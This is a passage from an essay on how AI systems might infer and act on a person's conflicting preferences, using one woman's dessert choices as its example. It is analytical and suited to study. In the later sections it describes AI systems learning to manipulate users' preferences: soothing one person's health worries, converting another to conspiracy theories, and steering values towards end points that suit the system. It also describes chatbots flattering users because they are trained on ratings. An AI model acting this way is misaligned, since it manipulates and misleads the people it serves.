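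She could try to bring her views about the weights into equilibrium too, but she would need weights to do that as well. The model has no special way to stop this regress. The helper faced the same regress when he tried to decide how to decide.

Another choice is whether the result or the process matters more. On one view, Mara's preferences are whatever has the highest score, and the steps are only a way to find it. On another, an account is justified because she reached it by the right steps, even if another account would score higher. Beisbart and colleagues lean towards the first view, but note that philosophers have paid little attention to the difference. It could matter to Mara if her helper calculates that a complete change of outlook would score slightly higher than the equilibrium she has worked out for herself, because he would need to know whether to mention it.

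### Can a fallacy survive?

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what counts as a mistake in reasoning. In 1981, L. Jonathan Cohen used reflective equilibrium to argue that experiments could not show people to be fundamentally irrational. He thought the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are sound, organized into a coherent system. He argued that a theory of people's underlying ability to reason has to draw on the same intuitions, so that ability can't fall short of the standards. He accepted that people make mistakes, but he saw these as slips, like those of a fluent speaker who garbles a sentence because she is tired.

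Separating an underlying ability from occasional slips is much like separating a reward function from a planner's mistakes. If Cohen's approach worked for preferences, Mara's own judgements, once made consistent, would set the standards for what counts as a lapse, so those standards could not be mistaken even when she failed to meet them.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that bad reasoning can be in perfect equilibrium. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a long run of red, a fair roulette wheel is more likely to land on black. Many people reason this way in particular cases and also accept the general principle when they hear it. Stich and Nisbett found it in a nineteenth-century logic textbook, whose author taught that the longer a die goes without showing a face, the more certain that face is to appear. His rule and his judgements agreed,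 but they were wrong. Beisbart and colleagues' formula would probably not have helped him, since his rule is simple and has many consequences.

A defender of Cohen can reply that the textbook author hadn't reflected enough. The author presumably also believed that dice have no memory, and he might have given up the rule if someone had shown him the conflict. This reply is often right, but he might instead have decided that dice have something like a memory. In the experiments on revising choices, people who saw such a conflict did not always resolve it in the expected way.

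Daniels's wide version allows a better reply. It requires the author to consider his own intuitions along with probability theory and the records of real dice, and the gambler's fallacy fits badly with the last two. But excluding fallacies this way means giving up Cohen's guarantee that people are rational. Edward Stein argued in 1996 that if the standards of reasoning depend on science and philosophy as well as on ordinary intuitions, people's underlying ability could fall short of them.

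Stich and Nisbett proposed that when someone calls an inference justified, she means that it accords with the reflective equilibrium of the people she regards as experts. This account works fairly well for probability, because most people will defer to statisticians. Experts on Mara's preferences are harder to identify. A dietician knows more than she does about sugar, and a psychologist may know more about self-control, but neither has special authority over how much an evening's pleasure should count for her.

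The comparison with the gambler's fallacy also fails because no experiment can test "My calm words show what I want". We can test the gambler's fallacy by spinning a roulette wheel, and black comes up no more often after a run of red. Wide reflective equilibrium can correct Mara's factual beliefs, such as how long her regret will last, but her answers at three and at nine may still differ when she has the facts right.

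### Is equilibrium enough?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more general objection in their 2010 paper "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" They grant for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium from a given starting point, but they doubt that people with different starting points would reach the same one. They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the view that we are sometimes morally required to kill people at random. If he makes his principles and his other judgements fit this view, the method gives no further grounds for criticizing it, yet he is hardly justified in holding it.

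A defender of reflective equilibrium could require that people start only from judgements that are reasonable to hold. Kelly and McGrath reply that the important question is then what makes a starting judgement reasonable, and that reflective equilibrium doesn't answer it.

Freivogel's simulations support part of this objection, because the starting point has a large influence on where people end up. But his results don't support the charge that the method leaves people as far apart as they began. He concludes that reflective equilibrium is best seen as a pluralist account of justification, on which several different equilibria can be justified. He adds that people who reach very different equilibria have a reason to re-examine their own. His model doesn't include this re-examination, because the people in it never learn what anyone else has concluded.

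Pluralism is a reasonable view for two philosophers who disagree about justice, since each can keep defending their own theory. It helps less when someone has to make a single decision. If Mara's afternoon judgements lead to the statement model and her evening judgements lead to the choice model, her helper can tell her that both positions are justified, but he still has to decide whether to order the cake.

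The helper could follow Freivogel's suggestion and show each Mara what the other has concluded. The afternoon Mara might then admit that some of her desserts are worth having, and the evening Mara that most are not. If both settled on dessert at celebrations and on Fridays, he would have a good reason to act on it, because she would accept the result at either time of day. But each might also take the other's conclusion as further evidence of bad judgement. The afternoon Mara already thinks a menu distorts her judgement, and the evening Mara may think her afternoon self just repeats what her mother says.

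The helper could respond by leaving out the judgements that temptation or family pressure has distorted, and Mara might well agree in general that he should. But he would first have to decide which of her judgements are distorted, and if he could do that, he would hardly need reflective equilibrium.

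## Would a person's idealised self settle the matter?

Mara's helper could not tell which of her judgements were distorted. Perhaps Mara could tell, if she were in a better position to judge. Imagine that she knew everything about sugar, regret and her mother's influence, and had years to think about dessert without ever getting hungry. That improved Mara is her idealised self. On a popular view, what counts is what her idealised self would want for the Mara who actually exists. (The last few words matter, because an idealised self with perfect willpower might happily keep a cake in her own fridge.)

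The view explains how people can be wrong about what they want. If Mara likes a frozen yoghurt because she thinks it contains no sugar, her idealised self would know that it does. The view also covers mistakes that have little to do with facts. A man whose hand is stuck under a boulder may be unable to face cutting it off, even though he will die if he doesn't. If he could think about it calmly, he would want himself to do it.

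On this view, whatever Mara's idealised self wants is right because her idealised self wants it, not because it matches preferences that were there all along. We can check a timekeeper's guesses against a clock, but we have nothing independent to check the idealised self's preferences against. So we can't choose a way of idealising Mara by seeing which one gives the right answers.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

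In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI system and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed.

The proposal concerns humanity as a whole but starts with individuals, and Yudkowsky expected that one person's reflection might not produce a single answer. He used "muddle" for contradictions among a person's extrapolated wishes and "spread" for cases where the outcome is unpredictable. The system would have little reason to act on wishes with a lot of muddle or spread. He also wanted it to take less agreement to stop the system from doing something than to make it act.

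Suppose Mara's helper simulates 1,000 courses of reflection, changing her mood and the order of the arguments each time. In 990 of them, she wants to keep having dinner with her friends. In 520 she wants to give up dessert, and in 480 she wants to keep it. The helper can confidently book the table and leave the dessert to her. This is a sensible way to avoid forcing an answer on her, but he still doesn't know whether she wants to give up dessert. The decision also falls to her present self, looking at the menu, rather than to her idealised self.

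Critics of coherent extrapolated volition have long argued that such accidents of mood and order could affect every important question. One defender accepts that they might. He imagines a thousand copies of a researcher he trusts, who live together in comfort and discuss what an AI system should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different groups might agree on very different plans, but he would be happy with one drawn at random. That seems reasonable if the alternative is a disaster that every group would reject, but a random draw wouldn't settle Mara's preference about dessert.

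The definition also relies on meta-preferences, because applying it requires knowing what sort of person Mara wishes she were. She wishes she were more disciplined and also more spontaneous.

### Which Mara?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it odd to inquire into values if the inquiry's conclusion is what makes them right. The inquiry could conclude that we should maximize bricks, and that would then be the right thing to do. His worry leads to three problems for idealised selves: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

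To rule out bricks, someone must choose how to idealise Mara. The helper could do this without consulting her, and the most natural choice is to give her all the facts. That would leave her main difficulty unsolved, because she could know to the minute how long tomorrow's regret will last and still not know how much it should count against tonight's pleasure. A being that really knew everything would also not be much like her, since it would need an enormous brain and concepts she has never had. If we could turn a dog into such a being, we probably wouldn't let it decide whether to put the original dog down, and it is hard to explain why Mara's case is different.

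The helper could instead idealise Mara using the way of reflecting she now prefers. Some days she wants to think everything through in a quiet room. On other days she distrusts quiet rooms, because her mother's opinions seem most convincing there. Each preference leads to a different idealised self. Even if she had only one such preference, it isn't clear why it should override her other preferences. If her favourite way of reflecting led to the conclusion that she should give up her friends, she would probably keep them and doubt the method.

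Or he could ask how an idealised Mara would want to be idealised. This is circular, like using the best voting system to find out which voting system is best. The idealised Mara may approve of the process that produced her, just as the preferences in a model can favour that model, but this is a very weak test of the process. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could also approve of the brainwashing.

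So the idealised self can't choose among Mara's meta-preferences until Mara or somebody else has chosen one idealisation over another. If her meta-preferences contradict each other, they may favour several different idealisations.

### The novel and the loop

Even after Mara has chosen a process, her idealised preferences can remain indeterminate. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Should her idealised self read it? She will think it opened her eyes if she reads it, and that she escaped clever brainwashing if she doesn't. Full information seems to require reading it, but imposing that requirement would settle the matter by stipulation.

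The order in which Mara reads may matter too. She could start with a pastry cook's memoir and come to see restraint as a failure to enjoy life, or start with a memoir about compulsive eating and come to see pleasure as a trap. She would read both books either way, but the first may shape how she understands the second. *Why we need a theory of human values* describes a related problem in extreme situations, where a person's choices, statements, regret and extrapolated volition might all conflict. Deciding which to follow would already require a theory of what people value.

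The helper might hope that more reflection would remove these differences. He could define Mara's preferences as whatever ten copies of her would agree on after thinking for a thousand years. But he could also choose a hundred copies, or a million years. Each extra copy might catch an error that the others had missed, so any stopping point seems arbitrary.

The third problem, passivity, is that a person who always defers to her idealised self may never learn to decide anything. Suppose Mara thinks she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She should now order the cake if she would order it, but she is waiting to find out whether she should before she decides. She can break the loop by ordering the cake, and on her theory she will have chosen correctly, but the theory didn't help her choose. A version of the view based on desires can avoid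 this particular loop, because desires tend to arise without a decision.

Passivity can also make people feel bound by an idealised self they would hate to become. One man worried that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, as though he would then have to accept the villain's values. He could instead treat this as an unpleasant fact about himself and reject those values. Mara can do the same if she learns that her idealised self would never eat with friends again.

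### Does the circle matter?

In "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom" (2008), Yudkowsky gives a general answer to complaints about circularity. He asks why we should trust induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. The obvious reason is that it has worked before, but that is itself an inductive argument. He then imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their method keeps failing, so they expect it to work next time.

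No one can refute these creatures from a standpoint that assumes nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that we should examine our ways of thinking with all the thinking we have, and change them if they fail by our best standards. He distinguishes this kind of circularity from an ordinary circular argument, which protects a claim from criticism. In his kind, a person can criticise any part of their thinking using the rest.

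This is a good answer to someone who demands a justification that assumes nothing. It also helps with brainwashing. A paperclip maximizer's approval of its own history doesn't oblige Mara to consider its views, and she can judge it by all her current beliefs and values and reject it.

But the answer doesn't help much if there are several stable end points that Mara finds reasonable. Suppose one course of reflection makes her a contented ascetic, while another makes her a contented regular at the pastry shop. Each has examined her whole outlook and found nothing to change. If the present Mara uses her whole mind to choose between them, she will favour the ascetic at three in the afternoon and the regular at nine in the evening. Everyone else has a reason to ignore the creatures who reject induction, because they keep making false predictions, but neither the ascetic nor the regular need make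 any.

### Why should consistency win?

Most idealised selves are consistent. Mara has to give something up to become consistent, and it is fair to ask why consistency should matter more than what she gives up.

A common argument is that people with inconsistent preferences waste money. Mara prefers cake to pie, pie to ice cream, and ice cream to cake. If she has ice cream, she should be willing to pay a penny to swap it for pie. She then swaps the pie for cake, and the cake for ice cream, at no charge. She ends up with the dessert she started with and a penny less, which seems like a good reason to make her preferences consistent.

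One critic replies that this judges Mara by the standards of someone who is already consistent. By her own standards, each of the three swaps got her a better dessert. She did lose a penny for nothing, but the critic asks why only that loss should count when deciding whether she should reform.

The critic also makes a more ambitious argument. If Mara thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, she is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2. By combining the two exchange rates, we can make her indifferent between any amounts of apples and money. If everything is worth the same to her, she has no more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent.

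I think this goes too far, because it draws out all the consequences of Mara's contradiction on her behalf. A person who followed her preferences wherever logic led would already be giving consistency a lot of authority. The critic also admits that slightly inconsistent people don't regard everything as equally good, and that people seem to become more consistent over time. The Cornell students did so within a few weeks. But this tendency doesn't show that people should become more consistent, and the critic's first point still stands.

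Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which three convictions conflict:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

If three of a scientist's beliefs about a planet conflicted, she would know that at least one was false, because there is only one set of facts about the planet. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can reason similarly. If there are no such facts, it is less clear why a person can't keep all three of her conflicting moral convictions and buy the suit. Scott Alexander, who imagined Bob and his prison sentences, is tempted by a similar view. If reasonable premises led to a terrible conclusion, he would look for other premises, and if he couldn't find any, he would refuse to extend his principles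 that far.

One reply is that many people want to be consistent. Carlsmith doesn't find this adequate, partly because it makes consistency one value among many. Most people, if asked, will say that their moral views should be consistent. They will also say that it would be wrong to torture their families, and few would give up that view for the sake of consistency. A defender could say that people would value consistency more if they thought about it for longer, but this assumes that longer thought has authority, which the appeal to consistency was supposed to justify.

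A more cautious defender would have people take only the steps towards consistency that they endorse. They would begin with changes that make sense from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and move slowly to riskier ones. They could even keep a copy of their original self with the power to veto the result. The defender expects that people who did this would still end up with very different views, without accepting a clever argument for something horrifying.

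That seems to me the best version of the proposal, since Mara doesn't have to give up anything just because a theory requires it. The afternoon Mara and the evening Mara would probably both agree to sleep more and to find out how much sugar is in the cake. They might also agree to stop buying biscuits that neither enjoys. But when they reach the cake itself, one would veto the next step that the other endorses.

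### Drifting until it stops

Armstrong worries instead about how far reflection can change people's values. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, he points out that many proposals define a person's values as whatever she holds when she no longer wants to change. That condition doesn't limit how much her values can change before then. He compares it to a game in which two players take turns undercutting each other for a small bonus. Each move benefits the player who makes it, but by the time neither wants to move again, they have lost nearly all the money they could have had.

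In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong imagines that he wants to be more compassionate, so he turns himself into someone who is, and who wants to be more compassionate still. After several rounds he values insects as much as people. Then he values rocks as much as people, and finally he gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be appalled by the result.

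An AI system that manages the process could also steer a person towards whatever end point suited it. Armstrong suggests removing this influence, but notes that the process would then become a random walk. Mara might still end up far from where she began, at a destination nobody chose. He doubts that it would be enough to forbid coercion and allow only relaxed conversation, because someone would have to define "coercion" and a very capable system might change a person's deepest values just by talking to her.

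His main remedy is to tie the process to its starting point by penalizing end points for their distance from the person's present values. The discussion of the post includes one way to measure distance. We ask how much worse things would be, by the person's present values, if somebody pursued the new values instead. Armstrong's synthesis gave Mara dessert about three nights a week, which scored 0.92 on her combined utility function. A later Mara who never ate dessert would score 0.70 on the same function, and one who ate it every night would score 0.60. The distances are

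0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 and 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32,

so the penalty is larger for the second.

A penalty like this would rule out destroying humanity for the sake of mountains, but it is less useful for choosing between two nearby versions of Mara. The helper needed a utility function for the present Mara to calculate the distances, and he got it from the weights and rules of the synthesis. Armstrong accepts that people's starting values are not well defined, but thinks we can still tell that some values are much further away than others. He also doesn't want to give the starting person a veto, since some of her preferences may rest on false beliefs.

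One reader of the post objected that distance is not always bad. He values literature and democracy, but he wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them with something he couldn't understand, provided they were happy and didn't suffer much. If Mara feels the same way about dessert but not about her friends, a helper should penalize some changes more than others. The helper would again have to consult her meta-preferences to find out which.

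### Would everyone end up in the same place?

These problems would matter less if nearly all careful reflection led to the same conclusions. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this is unlikely. It asks whether people will agree on what makes the future go best, and care enough to bring it about, but many of its arguments also apply to one person who reflects in different ways.

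They don't find present agreement very reassuring. Almost everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People who want pleasure and people who want their preferences satisfied can both support the same hospital, yet they may disagree completely once technology lets them pursue pleasure or satisfaction directly. People have also done little reflecting so far, and more of it could drive their views apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

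Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk. A person's expected distance from her starting point grows with the square root of time, so reflecting four times as long takes her about twice as far. If two people start at the same point and reflect independently, the expected distance between them is √2, or about 1.4, times the expected distance of either from the start. In this model, reflection drives people apart on average. Real reflection is presumably not entirely random, since arguments can move people in the same direction, and the main dispute is over how strongly they do so.

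If there are no objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the pull towards agreement is too weak. They point to "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic determine. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to decide which experiences are best. The idealising process has free parameters of its own, such as how to resolve inconsistencies, how much weight to give simplicity, and how far to let reflection take someone from her present views. Mara could set each of these in more than one way. If there are objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider agreement more likely, but they expect the truth to strike most people as strange, and people might not want to learn it or act on it.

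Very capable AI advisers might help less than one would hope. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people could one day run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. But many people would see the person who emerged as an alien and ignore her advice. Others would allow only reflection that protected a favourite belief, much as politicians pick advisers who already share their outlook.

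Optimists about convergence also reasonably point out that reflection often leads people to views they could have defended to their earlier selves, and that it makes sense to move towards the opinion of someone clever who has thought about a question for much longer. Some expect most reflective people to converge because they share a human nature, even if aliens would not. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill reports that a surprising number of people he has talked to expect convergence, including some who don't believe in objective moral facts.

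He calls widespread convergence "pretty unlikely" but doesn't give a probability. His figure of 5–10% is instead his estimate of the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best that is possible. It allows for the possibility that only some people converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else, so it can be well above zero even if widespread convergence is unlikely.

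Moorhouse and MacAskill also require more than rough agreement, because they argue that a future could lose most of its possible value through a small moral error. Rough agreement might be enough for Mara's helper, who only has to decide about dinner. Reflection may be fairly stable at first and lead to many different end points only when taken to extremes. One commenter on coherent extrapolated volition suspects this, and would stop after a moderate amount of extra intelligence and thinking time. This seems wise, but someone still has to choose what counts as moderate, and Mara's two answers about dessert already differed before she began reflecting.

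### What reflection can still do

The three problems count against treating the idealised self as an authority, but Mara can still treat her idealised self as an adviser. Hardly any course of reflection that Mara would take seriously ends with her wanting to eat bricks or torture cats, so she can be confident that she doesn't want to do those things. When nearly all her plausible idealised selves agree, she has a good reason to listen, even if they disagree about much else and nobody can say exactly which selves count as plausible.

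Mara can also choose advisers she understands. One could be a ghostly version of herself that can travel anywhere, watch anyone's life and see what would have happened if things had gone differently, but is no cleverer than she is. The ghost could watch all her dinners for the next ten years, with the cake and without it, and she would have good reason to trust what it told her. If the ghost then copied itself, built a civilization and returned with values she couldn't understand, she might reasonably trust it less, and no fact about the ghost would determine exactly when she should stop trusting it.

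On this approach, Mara has to make some choices that no idealised self can make for her. Carlsmith sees ethics as a very general way of deciding what to do, and doubts that it maps something already there. Mara could listen to all her advisers and then decide to become someone who has dessert at celebrations and doesn't apologise for it. Her decision would partly create that preference, rather than report one the helper had failed to find.

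It would still be a real decision, and a friend could respect it without knowing whether some wiser Mara would have made it. It need not be random, since she would care about the outcome and could give reasons for her choice. But Mara may decide one way in the afternoon and another in the evening, both times sincerely and after listening to the same advisers. Her helper would then have two conflicting decisions instead of two conflicting preferences, and still wouldn't know what to tell the waiter.

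## How can an AI system act while the choice stays open?

Mara's helper has to act when the waiter comes, even if nobody has settled which preference model is right. Even saying nothing has a result, because Mara then orders the cake. He could look for actions that every reasonable model supports, weigh the models against each other, or leave the decision to Mara. He could also stop asking what she wants and follow a rule about how helpers should behave. Any of these would let him act tonight, but each has a drawback and rests on its own normative assumption.

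### Acting where the models agree

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without first deciding which of their conflicting choices are mistakes. They describe a choice situation by the options on offer and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of a form. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y in any situation where x is also available. Writing C(X, d) for what she picks from the options X under condition d, the rule is

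x is better than y for her if y is never in C(X, d), for any X containing both and any d.

Suppose Mara sometimes picks her dinner in advance at three and sometimes at the table at nine. At both times she takes fresh cake over stale cake, so the helper can safely avoid stale cake. But she picks fruit over cake at three and cake over fruit at nine, so the rule doesn't settle the comparison that troubles her.

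The rule may leave very few comparisons. Suppose Mara ranked ten desserts at random under each condition. There are 45 pairs, and the probability that k conditions all agree about a given pair would be 1/2^(k−1). Two conditions would leave about 22 pairs on average, and five would leave about three. Real rankings are much more alike than random ones, so more comparisons would remain, but adding a condition can never restore a comparison.

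Discarding the choices a person makes under one condition can commit the helper to a model of her preferences. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to ignore choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, but Mara understands what cake is. If the helper still ignores everything she picks at nine because he thinks the menu clouds her judgement, fruit is unambiguously better than cake, but he has then adopted the statement model.

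He also has to decide which models to admit. If he admits every reward function that fits Mara's behaviour, he admits the negative of each one too, so the only comparison that can hold under all of them is that two actions are equally good. He therefore has to exclude the absurd models before looking for agreement. This exclusion is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one.

### Averaging over the models

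If the helper must act even where the models disagree, he can give each model a credence, the probability that it is right, and choose the action with the highest average score, weighted by credence. Suppose he thinks the choice model and the statement model are equally likely to be right. He can indulge Mara by ordering cake, block her by booking a restaurant without desserts, or ask her first.

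| Action | Choice model | Statement model | Average | Average if the statement model's scale is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indulge | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ask first | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Asking scores highest overall, although neither model ranks it first. But the units are as arbitrary here as in Armstrong's weighted sum. If the helper doubles the statement model's scale, blocking scores highest instead.

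If we multiply the statement model's scores by s, indulging averages 5, blocking averages 5s, and asking averages 3 + 3s. Asking has the highest average only if s is between two thirds and one and a half. So the helper needs to know how points on the two models compare, and a fairly small error would change his decision. Any view about how they compare is a normative assumption. It can be hard to notice, because doubling the statement model's scale has the same effect on the decision as raising its credence from one half to two thirds. A designer could truthfully say he gave the models equal credence while heavily favouring one of them.

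He might try to avoid this by rescaling each model so that the worst available action scores 0 and the best scores 1. Asking then scores highest again. But suppose the helper notices that he could also order three cakes, which would score 5 on the choice model and −10 on the statement model. On the statement model, the gap between indulging and blocking is now half the full range. After rescaling, indulging averages 0.75, asking 0.70, blocking 0.50 and the three cakes 0.25. The helper now orders one cake instead of asking, only because ordering three was also an option.

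The credences are also a problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain can update that estimate by looking at the clouds. Watching Mara's orders won't move the helper from 50%, because both models predict the same orders. His credences therefore work more like shares of a vote than estimates that will improve with evidence, and he has to decide how large a share each model gets.

### Asking Mara, or waiting

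Asking gets a score of 6 on the assumption that Mara's answer would be worth having. But her answer depends on the time of day, so before he can defer to her, he has to decide when to ask, how to phrase the question, whether a later answer cancels an earlier one, and what to do until she replies.

Asking someone about a preference may also create it, which is why Armstrong allowed only short questions. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), count this as a change in preferences, as when someone browsing a film streaming service settles on a ranking she didn't have before. The change may be harmless, since people form plenty of good preferences by answering questions.

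Designers can defer on a larger scale by leaving hard questions about values to later deliberation. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a future superintelligence would be more likely than us to be right on most topics, so designers should leave as much of the reasoning to it as they can. This gives them fewer chances to build in a mistake, but they also know less about what to build as they leave more open. If Mara tells a system to "do what I mean" when she doesn't know what she means, there may be nothing for even a very capable system to find.

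If the question is handed to a simulation of wise future people, somebody still has to choose the people and decide when they have finished, much as with an idealised self. A defender of deferral can reply that designers needn't make such elaborate choices. They could build systems that help whoever is using them, and people could then take decades to work out what they care about. This reply works well if most ways of deferring would turn out well and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. It works less well for Mara, who has dinner every night. Her helper has to follow some default about dessert while he waits for her considered view, and if he waits thirty years, that default will have decided most of her desserts.

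### Preferences the helper can change

A helper who waits for Mara to decide may still influence her decision. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a very similar example. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because a contented Alice is easier to satisfy. She ends up truly content, but the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

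Carroll and colleagues give each person a reward function for each state of mind she could reach. The AI system's actions can change her state of mind as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by all of her reward functions. Somebody then has to choose which of those functions the system should optimize.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them constantly if he came to believe them. He scores the first one he sees at −100 and each later one at 100, because by then he is a believer. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive by the third theory, so the system should always convert him.

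They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | What the system aims for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High scores at each moment from the person as she is then | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | A high score for the whole period from the person as she is at the end | It allows any influence that she approves of afterwards |
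| Initial reward | High scores throughout from the person as she was at the start | It can lock in her early views or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | High scores from the person as she would have become without the system | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but with her preferences changing only as they would have without the system | It may permit little except doing nothing |
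| Myopic reward | A high score for the next moment only | It still rewards quick tricks, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | High scores on one reward function that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her for the worse |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that none of her possible reward functions scores below doing nothing | There may be no such improvements |

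Some of these resemble methods already in use. Training a recommender system on clicks is close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is close to using final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Planning further ahead can make real-time reward a worse objective. For a person with two possible reward functions and a change she can't undo, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system has an incentive to change her if the change raises her long-run average score and the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose Mara averages 0.6 a night while she regrets her desserts, and would average 0.9 if someone talked her out of regretting them. Even if the talking lowered her total score by 30 points, a helper that looked more than 100 nights ahead would do it. Clickbait shows the opposite danger, because it raises tonight's score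 but drives users away later, so only a system that plans a short way ahead will choose it.

Serving a person's initial reward function can keep them in a life they hate, though it seems safer because the system gains nothing from making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then score every day at −10.

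ParetoUD, their own proposal, is closest to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. A policy qualifies if

expected score of the policy ≥ expected score of doing nothing, on every reward function the person could come to have.

The system then picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve on one reward function without making it worse on another. Each of the other seven objectives can lead to a policy that, on at least one of the person's reward functions, is worse than having no system. ParetoUD rules this out, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

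Inaction is also hard to define for Mara's helper, and the designer's definition decides whether he may order the cake. If Mara would place her own order when he does nothing, she gets cake either way, so ordering it for her is no worse than inaction on either model and he may do it. If she relies on him to place the order, doing nothing means no cake. The statement model then scores ordering cake below inaction, so he may not order it.

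These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better data about her wouldn't remove the difficulty. They also note that their framework expresses meta-preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. Mara could then object to someone talking her out of her regrets, but she might object at three and be grateful at nine. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change without a theory of how to do it. Like Armstrong, they would settle for an acceptable method rather than an ideal one.

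### Training people to fit the model

All the methods so far try to interpret people's answers as given. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead try to change how people answer, so that their answers fit the model a designer already uses. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system by asking people which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer and inferring a reward function from their answers.

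The participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Under one preference model, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the regret model, they prefer the path whose moves were closer to the best possible play. The two models may therefore disagree about a path where the vehicle collects a coin while moving away from the goal, with only the first predicting that people prefer it.

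Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards each model and compared them with control groups. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Points so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model's score for each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6 and 75.3 | 55.9 and 75.8 |
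| Teach people to apply the model | 10 | 53.7 and 75.5 | 68.8 and 75.4 |
| Teach it in one game and test it in another | 10 | 60.0 and 86.3 | 72.9 and 72.6 |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8 and 65.2 | 69.9 and 68.7 |

Showing people the scores or teaching them the model worked well for both the points model and the regret model. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers about ten points towards the points model. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not measurably move answers towards the regret model, perhaps because people already tended to answer that way. Most of the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

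Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers had told everyone what a coin was worth and could check the inferred reward functions against the true one. Influencing people often improved the inferred reward functions, but not always. When people learned the points model and then judged paths in the same game, the system usually failed to learn a good reward function from their answers, even though the answers fitted the model much better. The researchers suspect that the data lacked certain kinds of path.

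If Mara's helper trained her to answer by her calm judgement, her answers would fit the statement model better. But nobody has told Mara what a cake is worth, so he would have no true reward function to check the result against. He also couldn't tell by observing her whether he had changed only how she expressed her preferences, because observation can't separate her reward function from her planner.

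Teaching people to answer in a certain way can still be legitimate. It is reasonable to show voters how to rank candidates on a ballot, but not to train them to put a particular candidate first. The first kind of training seems acceptable if people know its purpose, if they remain free to say that the rule gives the wrong answer, and if something other than their trained answers shows whether it has helped. It also matters whether people agree with the rule, and following it is poor evidence that they do. In the single-game experiment, people who learned the points model rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret model. Yet about 75% of each group's answers fitted the model it had learned, so a designer who looked only at the fit would have missed the difference in agreement.

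### Standards for the job

Perhaps the helper should aim at something other than Mara's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

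They move away from preferences for several reasons. People build their preferences out of reasons and values, so preferences aren't the most basic thing to look for. Some values may not be measurable on a common scale, so a single reward function may fail to capture even one person's values. It is also unclear what satisfying a person's preferences would mean when they change or conflict across contexts, as Mara's do.

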